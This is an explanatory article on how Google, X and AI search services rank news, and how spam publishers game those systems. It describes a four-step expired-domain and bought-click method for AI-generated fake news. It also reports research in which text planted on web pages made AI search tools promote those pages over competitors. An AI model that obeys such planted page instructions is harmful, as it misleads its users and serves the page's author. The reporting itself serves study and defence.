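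Popularity can make a ranking more accurate. Germano and colleagues changed one assumption in their model so that everyone was equally likely to like or share a story close to their own view. Most people's views in the model are near the truth, so most likes and shares then went to accurate stories. Raising η from 0 to 100 reduced the average distance from the truth from 2.4 to 1.7, and engagement still increased. They suggest this could apply to restaurant reviews or health updates that have not become political. They also cite Facebook research finding that people with extreme views dominated the sharing of political and world news, but not of sport and entertainment.

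In the game, publishers would have no reason to use tricks if improving quality were an easier way to gain engagement. That is more plausible when readers can quickly check a claim, such as a football result, than when the evidence is in a council's procurement files.

A proxy can also be fairly safe if something else limits which stories it ranks. Suppose editors who could judge quality perfectly picked the best ten of the 1,000 stories, and clicks determined only which of the ten went first. The top story's expected quality would be above 2.6 even if clicks were unrelated to quality, compared with 2.29 when all 1,000 are ranked by engagement alone.

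## How do low-quality pages pass for news in search and Google Discover?

Ranking by clicks does less damage when editors have already chosen the stories, but a search engine has no editors to read billions of pages. Google instead estimates quality from things that software can detect, such as a site's age, the links to it and the number of reporters it appears to employ. Many of these are surface features, which usually accompany good journalism but which a publisher can produce without it. The owner of the umbrella website would need months to match the council investigation, but could buy an old domain name, install a newspaper-like layout and invent a dozen reporters in an afternoon.

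### Google's patent on ranking news

Google launched Google News in 2002 and applied for a patent on ranking news articles in September 2003, with Google News founder Krishna Bharat as one of the inventors. The application, *Systems and methods for improving the ranking of news articles* (2005), proposes an automatic rating of news sources, called a source rank. It lists thirteen numbered metrics for calculating the rank, plus the number of links to the site. The table shows most of them. The application gives reasons for only a few, so some of the middle column is inferred from how each metric works. The last column is not from the application.

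| Metric | What it was meant to indicate | How a site could imitate it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of non-duplicate articles | A productive newsroom | Reword other sites' stories |
| Average article length | Depth | Pad the text |
| Number of other articles on the same subjects | Coverage of important events | Follow trending topics |
| Speed of publication after an event | Ability to break news | Publish before checking |
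| Clicks from Google's news pages | Readers' preference | Write clickbait or buy clicks |
| Polls, prizes and the source's age | Public confidence | Buy an old site |
| Number of different bylines | Size of the staff | Invent reporters |
| Names that earlier articles on the story lack | Original reporting | Invent people and places |
| Range of topics | Breadth | Copy something for every section |
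| Number of countries that visitors come from | International reach | Buy traffic |
| Spelling, grammar and reading level | Professional writing | Use writing software |

One proposed formula divides each metric by its maximum, so that each runs from 0 to 1, and adds the results. Here is how that could work for four of the metrics, with made-up figures for a local newspaper and a site that invents its news.

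| Metric and maximum | Local newspaper | Fake news site |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per week (1,000) | 60, scoring 0.06 | 900, scoring 0.90 |
| Words per article (1,000) | 500, scoring 0.50 | 800, scoring 0.80 |
| Different bylines (500) | 10, scoring 0.02 | 200, scoring 0.40 |
| New names per story (10) | 6, scoring 0.60 | 6, scoring 0.60 |
| Total | 1.18 | 2.70 |

The system would then combine the source rank with each article's ordinary search score in a weighted sum. The newspaper would be at a disadvantage even if nobody cheated, because it is small. The application gives CNN and the BBC as examples of high-quality sources and suggests that "hometown news sources" may be worse.

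The test for original reporting is especially easy to fool because it rewards new names. An investigation might reveal a company that no other newspaper has mentioned, but a made-up story contains new names too. It would also score well on speed, because the system treats the publication time of the first article on a subject as the time of the event, and a made-up story is the first on its subject.

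A patent application doesn't show what a company actually does. Search Engine Watch's *Google News Patent & What May (Or May Not) Be Happening* cautions that Google might have been using all of these ideas, some of them or none. But Google kept renewing its claim to them and received a sixth version of the patent in 2019.

### Content farms and the Panda update

By 2010, some companies, which critics called content farms, were mass-producing articles to match what people searched for. Mail & Guardian's *Google demotes ‘low-quality’ websites in search overhaul* (2011) describes Demand Media as producing thousands of articles a day based on popular search terms. Its best-known site was eHow, which Los Angeles Times' *Google changes search formula to push down ‘low-quality’ sites* (2011) also uses as an example. Daniel Roth explained the method in Wired in 2009. Software estimated which topics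 would earn more in advertising than an article cost, and freelancers wrote the articles for about $15 each. The articles were usually relevant, correctly spelled and long enough, but the writer might know nothing about the subject.

Google responded in February 2011 with a ranking change meant to demote sites that added little value for users or copied from other sites. The change became known as Panda, after the engineer Navneet Panda. Google said in *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) that it noticeably affected 11.8% of queries.

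Senior Google engineers Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts told Wired how the company built its Farmer update. Google first sent pages to outside testers and asked them questions about trust. Search Engine Roundtable's *SEOs Chew On Wired's Interview With Cutts & Singhal On Farmer Update* (2011) excerpts two of these questions, which were whether testers would give a site their credit card details and whether they would give their children medicine it prescribed. Google then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from the ones they didn't, and built a classifier to make the same distinction among sites no tester had seen.

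The ranking used measurable features as a proxy for testers' trust, and that trust as a proxy for news quality. Either proxy could fail, because a tester might trust a well-designed page that was wrong, and the classifier might score pages higher for a feature that trusted sites only happened to share.

Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011), published in May, lists 23 questions that had guided the company's work. They include whether an article provides original reporting and whether it describes both sides of a story. But several concern impressions, such as whether the reader would expect to see the article in a printed magazine. Google withheld the actual ranking signals to stop publishers from gaming them, whereas Immorlica and colleagues suggest that publishing a formula could reduce wasted effort.

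Google had one independent check on Panda. A Chrome extension let people block sites from their search results, and Panda demoted 84% of the several dozen most-blocked sites, even though Google had not used the blocking data to build it. In April, Google (2011) began using data on blocked sites in its ranking in some "high-confidence situations". That may have improved the results, but it meant the blocked sites were no longer an independent check on the ranking.

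A CNET analysis that April found that, after Panda, news sites had risen in Google's results and sites with a lot of advertising had fallen. Cutts later said that Panda had cost Google enough revenue through its partners that the company had to mention it when reporting its earnings. But many site owners complained that copies of their articles now ranked above the originals, and Google asked the public for examples. Panda had made it harder to rank with shallow pages, but a site that copied a good article could still have many of the original site's features.

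### What quality raters do

Google still employs outside testers, roughly 16,000 by its own count, whom it calls quality raters. They follow a public handbook of more than 170 pages and mainly judge how good a page is, from "Lowest" to "Highest", and how well a search result meets the searcher's needs. For page quality, they consider experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust (E-E-A-T). Since January 2025, the handbook has required the lowest rating for pages that consist mostly of AI-generated text with little effort or originality.

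A rater's score does not change the ranking of the page being rated. Google uses the scores to check whether a proposed change to its ranking system brings up results that raters prefer. According to Google's *Systems and processes designed to surface useful information*, data scientists, product managers and engineers review these evaluations before deciding whether to launch a change.

Raters' scores also affect rankings indirectly. In the US government's antitrust case against Google, Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president in charge of search quality, testified that the company uses the scores to train some of its ranking models. A low score for one page can therefore help train a model to demote similar pages.

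Raters can look up a newspaper's reputation and notice that an author doesn't seem to exist, but they cannot spend months investigating, for example, whether a councillor rigged a contract. If they tend to trust pages that look professional, models trained on their scores may favor those pages too.

### What Google learns from clicks

Nayak testified at the 2023 antitrust trial that Google has a system called Navboost, which uses the previous 13 months of users' clicks to help choose results for a query. If most people who search for "council road contracts" skip the first result and settle on the third, Navboost can move the third up.

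Slides for an internal meeting in late 2016 put it more bluntly: "We do not understand documents. We fake it." According to the slides, Google could barely understand documents directly, so it watched how people reacted to them instead. Google's public statements gave a different impression. In 2019, the Google analyst Gary Illyes dismissed theories that click rates and time on a page affected rankings as "made up crap".

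The slides are old and simplify the system for an internal audience. Google began using the language model BERT in search in 2019 and has added more capable models since. The slides are good evidence that Google used clicks to make up for its systems' poor ability to interpret text, but not that those systems are still as limited today.

In May 2024 the search consultants Rand Fishkin and Mike King published analyses of about 2,500 pages of leaked Google documentation. The pages describe thousands of fields that Google's systems can store, including "good clicks", "bad clicks" and a score for a site's authority. One field holds a language model's estimate of the effort behind an article. Another records when Google first saw a site, which Google uses to hold back new spam, according to a note in the documentation.

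Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against drawing conclusions from "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information". The leak shows that the fields existed, but not their weights or which ones Google was using, so much of what consultants have written about their importance is inference.

Click histories are also less useful for news than for most searches, because a new story has no clicks yet. A system therefore has to rely more on other information, such as the site's reputation. Notes from a February 2025 interview with the Google engineer HJ Kim, released in the antitrust case, describe Google's quality score as mostly fixed and tied to the site, not the query. Kim traced the work on the score back to content farms and said AI was making the quality problem worse.

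### AI-generated sites in Google Discover

Content farms used to pay freelancers for each article, but a language model can write one for almost nothing. It can also fix the grammar, add a plausible author and produce a suitable picture. Discover is attractive to publishers of such articles because it shows them to people who haven't searched for anything. The British publisher Reach said in late 2024 that Discover had become its biggest source of visitors.

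The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach started looking into AI-generated news sites in early 2024, after noticing sites he had never seen before. He publishes his findings on the technology news site Next. The early counts below come from *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms* (Waugh, 2025), an article in the trade magazine Press Gazette.

| Date | AI-generated news sites found |
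|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 70 |
| October 2024 | 250 |
| July 2025 | More than 4,000, mostly in French |
| November 2025 | More than 8,300 in French, 300 in English and 150 in German |
| November 2026 | About 20,000 |

The totals do not show how fast the number of sites grew, because some of the increase probably comes from better searching. Manach began alone, then worked with journalism students and reporters from the newspaper Libération, and later released a browser extension that warns people about the sites. It is also hard to be sure that an article is AI-generated, and one that is may still be accurate. Outsiders cannot easily check the list, which is mostly secret because operators tend to move to new addresses when exposed.

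But many of the articles were false. According to Waugh, Discover recommended stories claiming that France would abolish banknotes in October 2025 and that the government would take money from savings accounts to pay for the war in Ukraine. Human journalists on other sites repeated a false report that cars over ten years old would need an annual inspection. Manach found 120 companies and individuals behind the sites. They make money from advertisements, often placed through Google's own advertising service, or by selling links that raise other sites' rankings.

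By October 2025 the problem had reached Britain. Waugh (2025), in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*, reported on invented stories about pensions and driving licences. One, about new rules for drivers over 62, had an estimated 41 million views on Discover. Two more, which claimed that the government was raising the pension age, had more than 10 million views, though it is unclear whether that figure is for each story or for both combined.

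The stories were certainly false, and Google did not deny recommending them. The numbers are less certain because they come from Marfeel and Newzdash, commercial tools that estimate what people see in Discover, and Google has not published its own. Malcolm Coles, the consultant who found the stories, admitted that the tools are imperfect because every feed is personalised, but said he had never known their estimates to be too high. He suggested that more than half the country might have seen the driving story, which would be true only if few people saw it more than once.

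Google replied that its systems kept "the vast majority" of mass-produced, low-quality content out of Discover and kept Search "99% spam-free", but it gave no figure for Discover. Even a very high success rate would be compatible with what Coles found, because if a filter stops 9,999 of 10,000 fake stories and the remaining one reaches the top of the feed, millions of people can still see it.

### Lapsed domains and bought clicks

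A few weeks later, Waugh (2025), in *Google promises Discover ‘fix’ as more fake AI stories top rankings*, reported a second wave of fake stories. A false story about free television licences for people over 60, published on a site called "mountainbrooksolarproject", was visible to an estimated 2.95 million people. Similar stories appeared on sites named after a school and a coastal events company.

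Coles said that the spammers were "probably" buying lapsed domains, meaning web addresses whose owners had stopped paying for them. In October he had described the sites as brand new. Manach, who has studied the French operators for longer, described the usual method to Waugh:

1. Buy an expired domain that used to appear in Google News or Discover.
2. Install a fast, simple design that suits Google's specifications for mobile phones.
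3. Find out what is popular on social media, and generate several articles about it with large pictures and clickbait headlines.
4. Post the links in Facebook groups or buy fake visits, so that Google's systems register interest in the stories.

Operators call the last step, buying visits, the "spark". That step is fraud, but the rest of the method works even if every click is real. For example, a worried pensioner who opens a story about losing a free bus pass is genuinely interested in it.

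A site with a solar project's name published a false story about television licences. Coles's view that somebody bought the lapsed domain is plausible, and registration records could confirm it. It is harder to establish that the old domain helped the story rank. The leaked documentation includes a field for the date when Google first saw a site, which might explain such an effect, but it does not show that Discover uses the field or that Google keeps the original date when a domain changes hands. Testing this would require publishing similar stories on old and new domains and comparing how many people saw them.

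Google had already banned the practice. In March 2024 it added "expired domain abuse" to its spam policies, along with "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to manipulate rankings. The stories therefore got through because Google failed to detect them or act in time. In November 2025 it told Waugh that it was working on a fix for this type of spam.

Copying can also make a false story look confirmed. When Waugh searched for the false bus pass story, dozens of sites had it. Google's Top Stories uses heavy coverage by other news sources as a sign that an event matters, and readers who search for a claim to check it may likewise take heavy coverage as a sign that it is true. Nobody outside Google knows whether the copies helped the story in Discover.

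### Headlines written by Google

In December 2025 The Verge found that Google was also adding its own short AI-generated headlines above publishers' stories in Discover. One read "Steam Machine price revealed", but the Ars Technica article below it did not reveal the price of the games console. Google called the headlines a small experiment.

In January 2026 Google told The Verge that the headlines were now a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction". It said that they described a topic covered by several sites and were not rewrites of individual headlines. A reader who sees the headline above one publisher's story may not notice that difference, and could blame the publisher for Google's mistake.

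Google did not explain how it had measured satisfaction. Whatever the method, satisfied readers may not be well informed. Someone who glances at "price revealed" and scrolls on may be happy, but will not find out that the headline was wrong.

Later in 2026, Google tested AI headlines in ordinary search results. It told CJR, a magazine about journalism, that this was a small experiment to match titles to people's queries, and that it had no plans to roll it out. By June, Discover had started to replace some links to publishers with AI-written summaries of related stories, according to *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026). Such summaries also involve a language model in deciding what counts as news, which raises separate problems.

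### Penalties and filters in 2026

Google made an unusually large number of spam updates in 2026. It explained at an event in Europe that there was much more new content than before, and that it was using AI to catch more of the spam (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Spam Updates Use AI To Find AI Spam*). Its search advocate John Mueller warned publishers against quick tricks for ranking in AI search because Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*), but a site that earns thousands of dollars a day may be worth running even if it is eventually caught. *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected* (Montti, 2026) describes work by Google researchers on why AI spam is getting harder to catch and why filters that judge each page by its text may no longer be enough.

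On the night of 3 November, Google removed nine large French sites from Discover. *Google déréférence 9 des plus gros sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), an AI-written digest in Le Fil IA, summarises the report by Next, which broke the story. The monitoring service 1492.vision estimated that the nine sites had supplied about 2% of the articles Discover showed in France. Eight of them had regularly been among the ten most visible AI-generated news sites on Discover.

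Three of the nine sites belonged to magazines published by Reworld Media, including Marie France, and one belonged to another press group. A contractor called SICESI ran the other five, four of them on web addresses belonging to the newspapers Ouest-France and 20 Minutes. None was an obscure site on a lapsed domain. Readers who saw the name of a newspaper they knew had good reason to trust the site. A source rating might have been wrong for the same reason, for instance if "trucmania.ouest-france.fr" had been given Ouest-France's score.

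1492.vision obtained an email to one of the publishers in which Google cited "major spam problems", scaled content abuse, cloaking (showing Google a different page from the one readers see), and repeated or flagrant violations. The email establishes Google's reasons in one case, but it does not show that all nine sites did the same things. In early October, Google had changed its rules to penalise invented author profiles and require publishers to check AI-generated content by hand. Next asked Google whether these sites complied, but had received no answer when the report came out. The publishers can apply for a review once they have thoroughly revised their content.

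A month later, on 4 December, Google described its filters at a conference in Zurich. *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the slides, in which Google said that spammers were using AI to mass-produce low-quality content, or "AI slop", and that this was harming trust in Discover. Google had therefore brought in signals from Search that target such content. In 2025 it had described Discover as only minimally aligned with Search ranking. Schwartz guesses that Discover's stories are often too new for many of Search's signals to work.

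The slides also show what Google calls an "Eligibility Gate". Content that breaks Google's policies fails a compliance check, low-quality content fails an E-E-A-T check, and only what Google considers safe and trustworthy can appear. Position Zéro's *Google Discover* (2026), a French account of the event, places this gate before Discover recommends anything to users. Southern (2026), in *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*, describes the same two filters. This is safer in principle, because engagement decides only among items that have passed a quality test. How much safer depends on whether the test can distinguish a newspaper from a site that imitates one, and the slides do not show how Google measures expertise or trust.

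As evidence that the new signals work, Google reported that "user feedback reports and negative card interactions decreased substantially". It gave no numbers, and according to Position Zéro, some of the improvement may have come from a February update to Discover. The measure also relies on users' reactions, so it can detect a drop in pages that people recognise as rubbish but can miss false stories that they believe. A pensioner who believes a false story that the retirement age has changed, for example, has no reason to report it.

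## What changes when a language model judges the content?

A language model can analyze an article before anyone clicks on it. It might detect that an investigation into a councillor identifies its source documents and includes the councillor's denial, while a man who calls everyone a thief offers no evidence. A ranking system that could judge reporting this way would have less need for clicks, replies or domain age.

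The Technology Express reports that Elon Musk promised something similar in October 2025, when he said that X's large language model (LLM), Grok, would "literally read every post and watch every video". Bekavac and Mayer note that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has told investors that the company is "working on merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind Facebook and Instagram.

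Musk's stated purpose was to match users with relevant posts, which is different from judging whether a post is good journalism. A model can read a whole article just to predict more accurately who will click on it. X still ranks by predicted reactions, and Grok's judgments reach the feed mainly as labels.

### Grok's labels on X

Grox, a part of X's system, sends posts to language models and records the results. In *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found that Grox's output in the May 2026 code included a quality score and a "slop score". Bekavac and Mayer found 13 Grok annotations in X's older code, including "low quality" and "spam". Some of these annotations fed into filters, the ranking model or a multiplier on the post's score. The published settings had the whole layer switched off, though X may use different settings.

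In November 2026, X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. By early December, according to Mick, it was looking up these labels for the top 200 posts it might show each user.

| Label or score | Effect on the post | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Reply bait | Predicted replies no longer count; the post also gets the click label | X's description and the label lookup, but not the final switch |
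| Share bait | Predicted shares no longer count, including private messages and copied links | Same |
| Click bait | Predicted clicks no longer count | Same |
| "LLM slop" | A 30-day label for machine-written replies; effect on the score unknown | The check exists |
| Quality and slop scores | Unknown in the current feed | The output fields, but not the instructions to the model |
| Possible spam | X does not recommend the post to people who don't follow its author | X's label report states the effect |

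The bait labels could change the order of the three example posts. With a like worth 0.708, a reply 5 and a repost 1, the umbrella headline scores 0.19, the investigation 0.11 and the provocative post 0.22. Replies account for 0.20 of the provocative post's score, so if Grok labels it as reply bait, its score drops to 0.02 and the investigation moves up to second place.

A click label would barely change the umbrella headline's score. X multiplies the predicted chance of a click by 0.274, so a 3% chance adds only 0.008. Most of the headline's score comes from likes and reposts, which these labels don't affect.

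It is also unclear whether the provocative post would get a label, because its author insults the council but never asks anyone to reply. X's payment rules suggest that X is targeting more explicit requests. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reports that X removes people from its revenue-sharing programme if they solicit engagement three or more times, with posts such as "I'll follow everyone who replies". Yet Nikita Bier later called the reply predictor the largest contributor to ragebait, according to 404 Media. A label for posts that request replies will miss many posts that provoke replies without asking for them. It might instead catch the local newspaper asking, "Did you work on these road repairs? Tell us what you saw."

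### Checking the labels from outside

X's help page, *About specific instances when a post's reach may be limited*, says that X may restrict posts "determined to be low quality". The released code does not define the term. X also withholds the instructions it gives its models. A comment in the code, quoted in onyxdigital's *Demoted, but not labelled*, says this is "to reduce gameability".

A label's name is a poor guide to its meaning. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Meta's AI agent Muse, which described some blocked web addresses as being on a "safety blocklist" that included The New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press. Publishing the model's instructions would help, but a language model can give different answers to the same question. X stores Grok's annotation for each post, so an auditor who reran the model might not get the label that X used.

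X released a label report alongside its code in August, saying it wanted people to judge for themselves "whether the system is fair", according to Social Media Today. A developer who tried it for Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker, "Under the hood"* (2026) learned that X had labelled 2 of 383 posts as possible spam in July, but the report did not identify them. A newspaper editor with the same result could not tell whether one of the two stories X had held back was a council investigation.

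The report can also omit demotions. In the August code, Grok scores some replies from 0 to 3. A score of 0 normally triggers a label and sets the reply's ranking score to zero. Onyxdigital found that government accounts and accounts with a high reputation score are exempt from the label, but their replies can still get a ranking score of zero. If the report shows only labels, these account holders will not learn of the demotion. This code ranks replies, and X may not treat news articles the same way.

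Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that X's earlier code openly contained measurements of Republican and Democratic posts, whereas a trained model can contain political preferences that nobody can find by reading the code. Bekavac and Mayer found a Grok label for a post's political leaning, but nothing in the released code used it for ranking.

### Writing for AI search

AI search services usually choose sources in two steps. A retriever finds pages that seem relevant to a question, then a language model reads some of them and writes an answer, citing the ones it uses. Publishers can try to influence either step.

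Early research suggested that small edits to a page could make AI answers draw on it much more. In *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues used a benchmark of 10,000 queries to test rewritten pages. They measured how much of an AI answer drew on each page, giving more weight to text near the start of the answer. Adding quotations, statistics or citations raised a page's visibility by up to 40%, but keyword stuffing did not help. Adding citations more than doubled the visibility of pages that started in fifth place, while the top page lost about 30%.

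*C-SEO Bench* (2025), a later test by Haritz Puerto and colleagues, mostly reversed that result. It tried such methods on question answering and product recommendation, with three subject areas for each. Most of the methods did little, and they often made a page rank lower. Moving a page higher in the list given to the model, as conventional search optimisation tries to do, worked much better. The gains also shrank as more publishers used the same method, because when one page became more visible, others became less so.

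The newer result is partly reassuring, because a fake news site cannot count on a few invented statistics to get cited. But it also means the retriever's mistakes carry over into the answer. If a site reaches the top of the list with an old domain name and bought clicks, the language model may give it more attention because of its rank.

Some publishers put instructions to the model in their pages. Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr showed in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) that text planted on a page could make AI search tools promote that page over competitors. They tested this on the live services Bing and Perplexity. Service providers can train models to ignore such instructions, but people will keep trying new wording to get around the training.

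### What models find convincing

When pages disagree, a model has to choose between their claims. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), Jakob Schuster and colleagues gave 13 openly available models conflicting claims from different kinds of sources. The models favored claims from governments and newspapers over those from individuals and social media accounts, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference.

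That weakness matters for news because stories are so easy to copy. A model that counts each copy as further evidence could rate the false bus pass story as credible and the council investigation as doubtful on the morning it is published.

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Alexander Wan, Eric Wallace and Dan Klein collected real web pages that gave opposing answers to disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and edited the pages to see what changed a model's answer. Making a page more obviously relevant to the question had a large effect. Adding scientific references or using a more neutral tone made little difference, although people often treat both as signs of reliability.

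The models in that study are several generations old, and newer ones may weigh evidence better. Still, the result shows that a model can read a whole page and be swayed by something other than the evidence on it. A site that repeats the question "Did the councillor rig the road contracts?" and answers it confidently could rank above an investigation that explains what the records do and do not prove.

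### The preference for machine-written text

Retrievers can also favour text because of how it is written. A neural retriever turns the question and each page into lists of numbers and ranks pages by how closely the lists match. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2024), Sunhao Dai and colleagues had language models rewrite human passages without changing their meaning, then mixed the two versions. Neural retrievers tended to rank the rewritten versions higher. Older methods that match words did not show this preference.

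Haoyu Wang and colleagues proposed an explanation in *Perplexity Trap* (2025). Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words or word fragments, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th one after seeing those before it. If every probability is 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity because models tend to choose likely words. Wang and colleagues generated versions of the same documents with different perplexities and found that retrievers gave the lower-perplexity versions higher relevance scores. They also developed a correction that estimates this effect and subtracts it from the score.

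The bias could especially hurt original reporting. An investigation may contain unfamiliar surnames, contract numbers and a company that no newspaper has mentioned before, all of which are hard to predict. A chatbot's smooth summary of it would probably have lower perplexity. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not compare investigations with summaries. The correction shows that neural retrievers do not have to have this bias.

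### How AI answer services choose news

A July 2026 study by the Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation found that services differ in the kinds of sources they rely on. The study put 675 queries on five news topics to five systems in Germany, according to a summary in EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. ChatGPT and Perplexity mainly used journalistic sources, while Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews relied more on governments and civil society groups. Private blogs and social media posts also appeared occasionally.

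Government sources are often the best place to find an election date or the text of a new law, but they are a poor choice when the government is the subject of the story. If someone asks about a council's road contracts, a system that trusts official pages may cite the council's press release and leave out an investigation into the contracts. Counting sources by type cannot show whether this happened, because the right source depends on the question.

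In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), Kai-Cheng Yang studied a much larger set of answers, with more than 366,000 citations, from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google models. The answers came from a website where users compare two answers and vote for the better one. Only 9% of the citations were to news sources. Most of those went to a few outlets. Left-leaning outlets were overrepresented, and low-credibility ones were rare.

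Neither the quality nor the political leaning of the cited news significantly affected user satisfaction. A company that tuned its service to win users' votes would therefore have little incentive to find better news sources. These votes are also an engagement signal, so a company that replaces a feed with a chatbot can still optimise for engagement.

The Agora study also found that Claude had cited sites in the Pravda network several times. These sites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. One explanation is that the network publishes so much to influence AI models. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues tested this explanation on four chatbots in 2025 for the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. About 8% of the answers referred to Pravda sites and 5% repeated disinformation. The references mostly appeared when reliable sources had written little about the subject, so Alyukov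 and colleagues blamed gaps in coverage more than deliberate manipulation. A local story that only one newspaper covers leaves the same kind of gap.

A service can also get the facts right and credit the wrong site. Velora, a company that makes an AI research tool, calls this "fact laundering". According to EU DisinfoLab, Velora tested its own tool and products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity, and found that all of them sometimes cited a blog or content farm instead of the original source. This happened in 5% of research briefs from the best product and nearly half of those from the worst. Velora has a commercial interest in the comparison, but it found the problem in its own product too. The error does little harm to a reader who gets an accurate account of the council investigation from a copy, but the newspaper that spent four months on the investigation loses a visitor.

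### Do models agree with expert raters?

In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models* (2025), Yang and Filippo Menczer asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models' rankings agreed closely with one another (average correlation 0.79) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50). Larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information, while smaller ones made more errors.

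Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they are trained on much of the same text and can share the same mistakes. All nine also rated left-leaning American outlets more favourably than experts did, and assigning a model a partisan role shifted its ratings towards that party. These models are no longer the best available, so 0.50 may understate what current ones can do.

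The test also measured what models remembered about outlets, since they did not read an article and check its reporting. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Edoardo Loru and colleagues compared six models with NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and human participants to examine how models reach such ratings. The models' ratings often resembled the experts', but Loru and colleagues concluded that the models relied on word associations and patterns from training, while people used more deliberate criteria.

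A model could get a high correlation in either study just by having learned the published ratings. Its scores would then repeat the source ratings without adding information about the individual article. A better test would give experts and models unfamiliar articles with the outlets' names removed, including some with errors detectable only by checking the original documents.

### Why text alone may not expose AI spam

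A mathematical limit helps to explain the Google finding, reported by Montti, that content filters may no longer be enough to catch AI spam. Vinu Sankar Sadasivan and colleagues set out this limit, which applies to all such detectors, in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023). In its simplest form:

share of AI pages caught ≤ share of human pages wrongly flagged + d

The distance d measures how much the statistical patterns of AI text and human text differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. If d is 0.1 and a search engine's detector can wrongly flag at most 1% of human pages, it can catch at most 11% of AI pages when it reads each page on its own. This maximum falls as models get better at imitating people.

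Looking at a whole site can help a lot. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues showed in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that small differences become detectable across many samples. With the same d of 0.1, counting suspicious pages among 1,000 independent articles could keep both kinds of error below 1%, assuming each site is entirely human-written or entirely machine-written. Mixed sites would be harder to classify, and some of the French sites that Google removed from Discover were on the web addresses of real newspapers.

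A filter can also look at how fast a site publishes, who owns it and whether its visitors are real, but operators can change these things too. Montti (2026), in *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*, describes 24 hours of updates from X as it tried to counter chatbot spam that kept changing.

Even a perfect AI detector would not reliably identify bad journalism. It would penalise an accurate story that a reporter had tidied up with a model, and it would miss a false report of a pension cut that a person wrote without AI.

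### The investigation and its imitation

A language model would probably rank the three example posts by quality of reporting better than a count of clicks or replies would. The text itself shows that the umbrella headline leaves out the only interesting fact and that the angry post has no evidence. The model would also not penalise the investigation for missing clicks from hurried readers who had learned enough from its headline. Nor would it reward a post for already having a lot of likes, as long as nobody gave it the like count.

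A fourth item would be harder to judge if it were a fake news site's own council investigation, with invented contracts and an invented company, and a convincing denial from the councillor. If its text were as detailed and careful as the real investigation's, a model that saw only the text would have no basis for scoring the real one higher. The site could score many versions with a similar model and publish the best one, much as Upworthy tested headlines on readers.

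A model with access to procurement records could look up the contract numbers, check who owns the company and detect if neither exists. This would be a real improvement over both engagement and surface features, because the forger would have to fake the records too. But it works only when the evidence is available. The newspaper's most important document may have come from a council employee who gave it to a reporter in confidence, and a model without access to it may score the true story no higher than the invented one.

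## Does ranking by engagement lower the quality of news people see?

Feeds such as X's still rank posts mainly by predicted reactions, even when a language model also labels them. Researchers measure the effect on the news people see by comparing a ranked feed with an alternative, usually a chronological one, and the result depends on what they count. Suppose a chronological feed of 100 posts has 20 news links, 4 of them to low-quality sources, while a ranked feed of the same length has 8 news links, 2 of them to low-quality sources. Ranking has cut news links by 60% and low-quality links by half, but it has raised the low-quality share of news links from 20% to 25%. What people click, share or comment on has to be measured separately, because they ignore most of what they see.

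The clearest evidence is that ranked feeds on Twitter, and later on X, showed much less news than chronological ones. Compared with chronological feeds, the share of news that was low-quality was lower in Facebook's ranked feed in 2020 but higher for some accounts on Twitter in 2022. Links to low-quality sources get slightly more reactions than other news links posted by the same user, even on a platform that doesn't rank by engagement.

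### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment. Researchers working with Meta randomly gave some consenting users chronological feeds, while others kept the usual ranked ones, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election.

The chronological feeds contained more content from untrustworthy sources, though critics of engagement ranking might have expected less. The figures below come from *First Findings from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Election Study Released*, a summary by the Annenberg School for Communication, where one of the project's researchers works.

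| Content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with a chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with a chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

On Facebook, a 68.8% increase under the chronological feed would raise untrustworthy content from 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. Even if people with chronological feeds saw a fifth fewer posts, in line with the drop in their time on the site, they would still have seen about a third more untrustworthy content in total. But the chronological feed also made Facebook more civil, so whether ranking lowers quality depends on which measure of quality a reader cares about.

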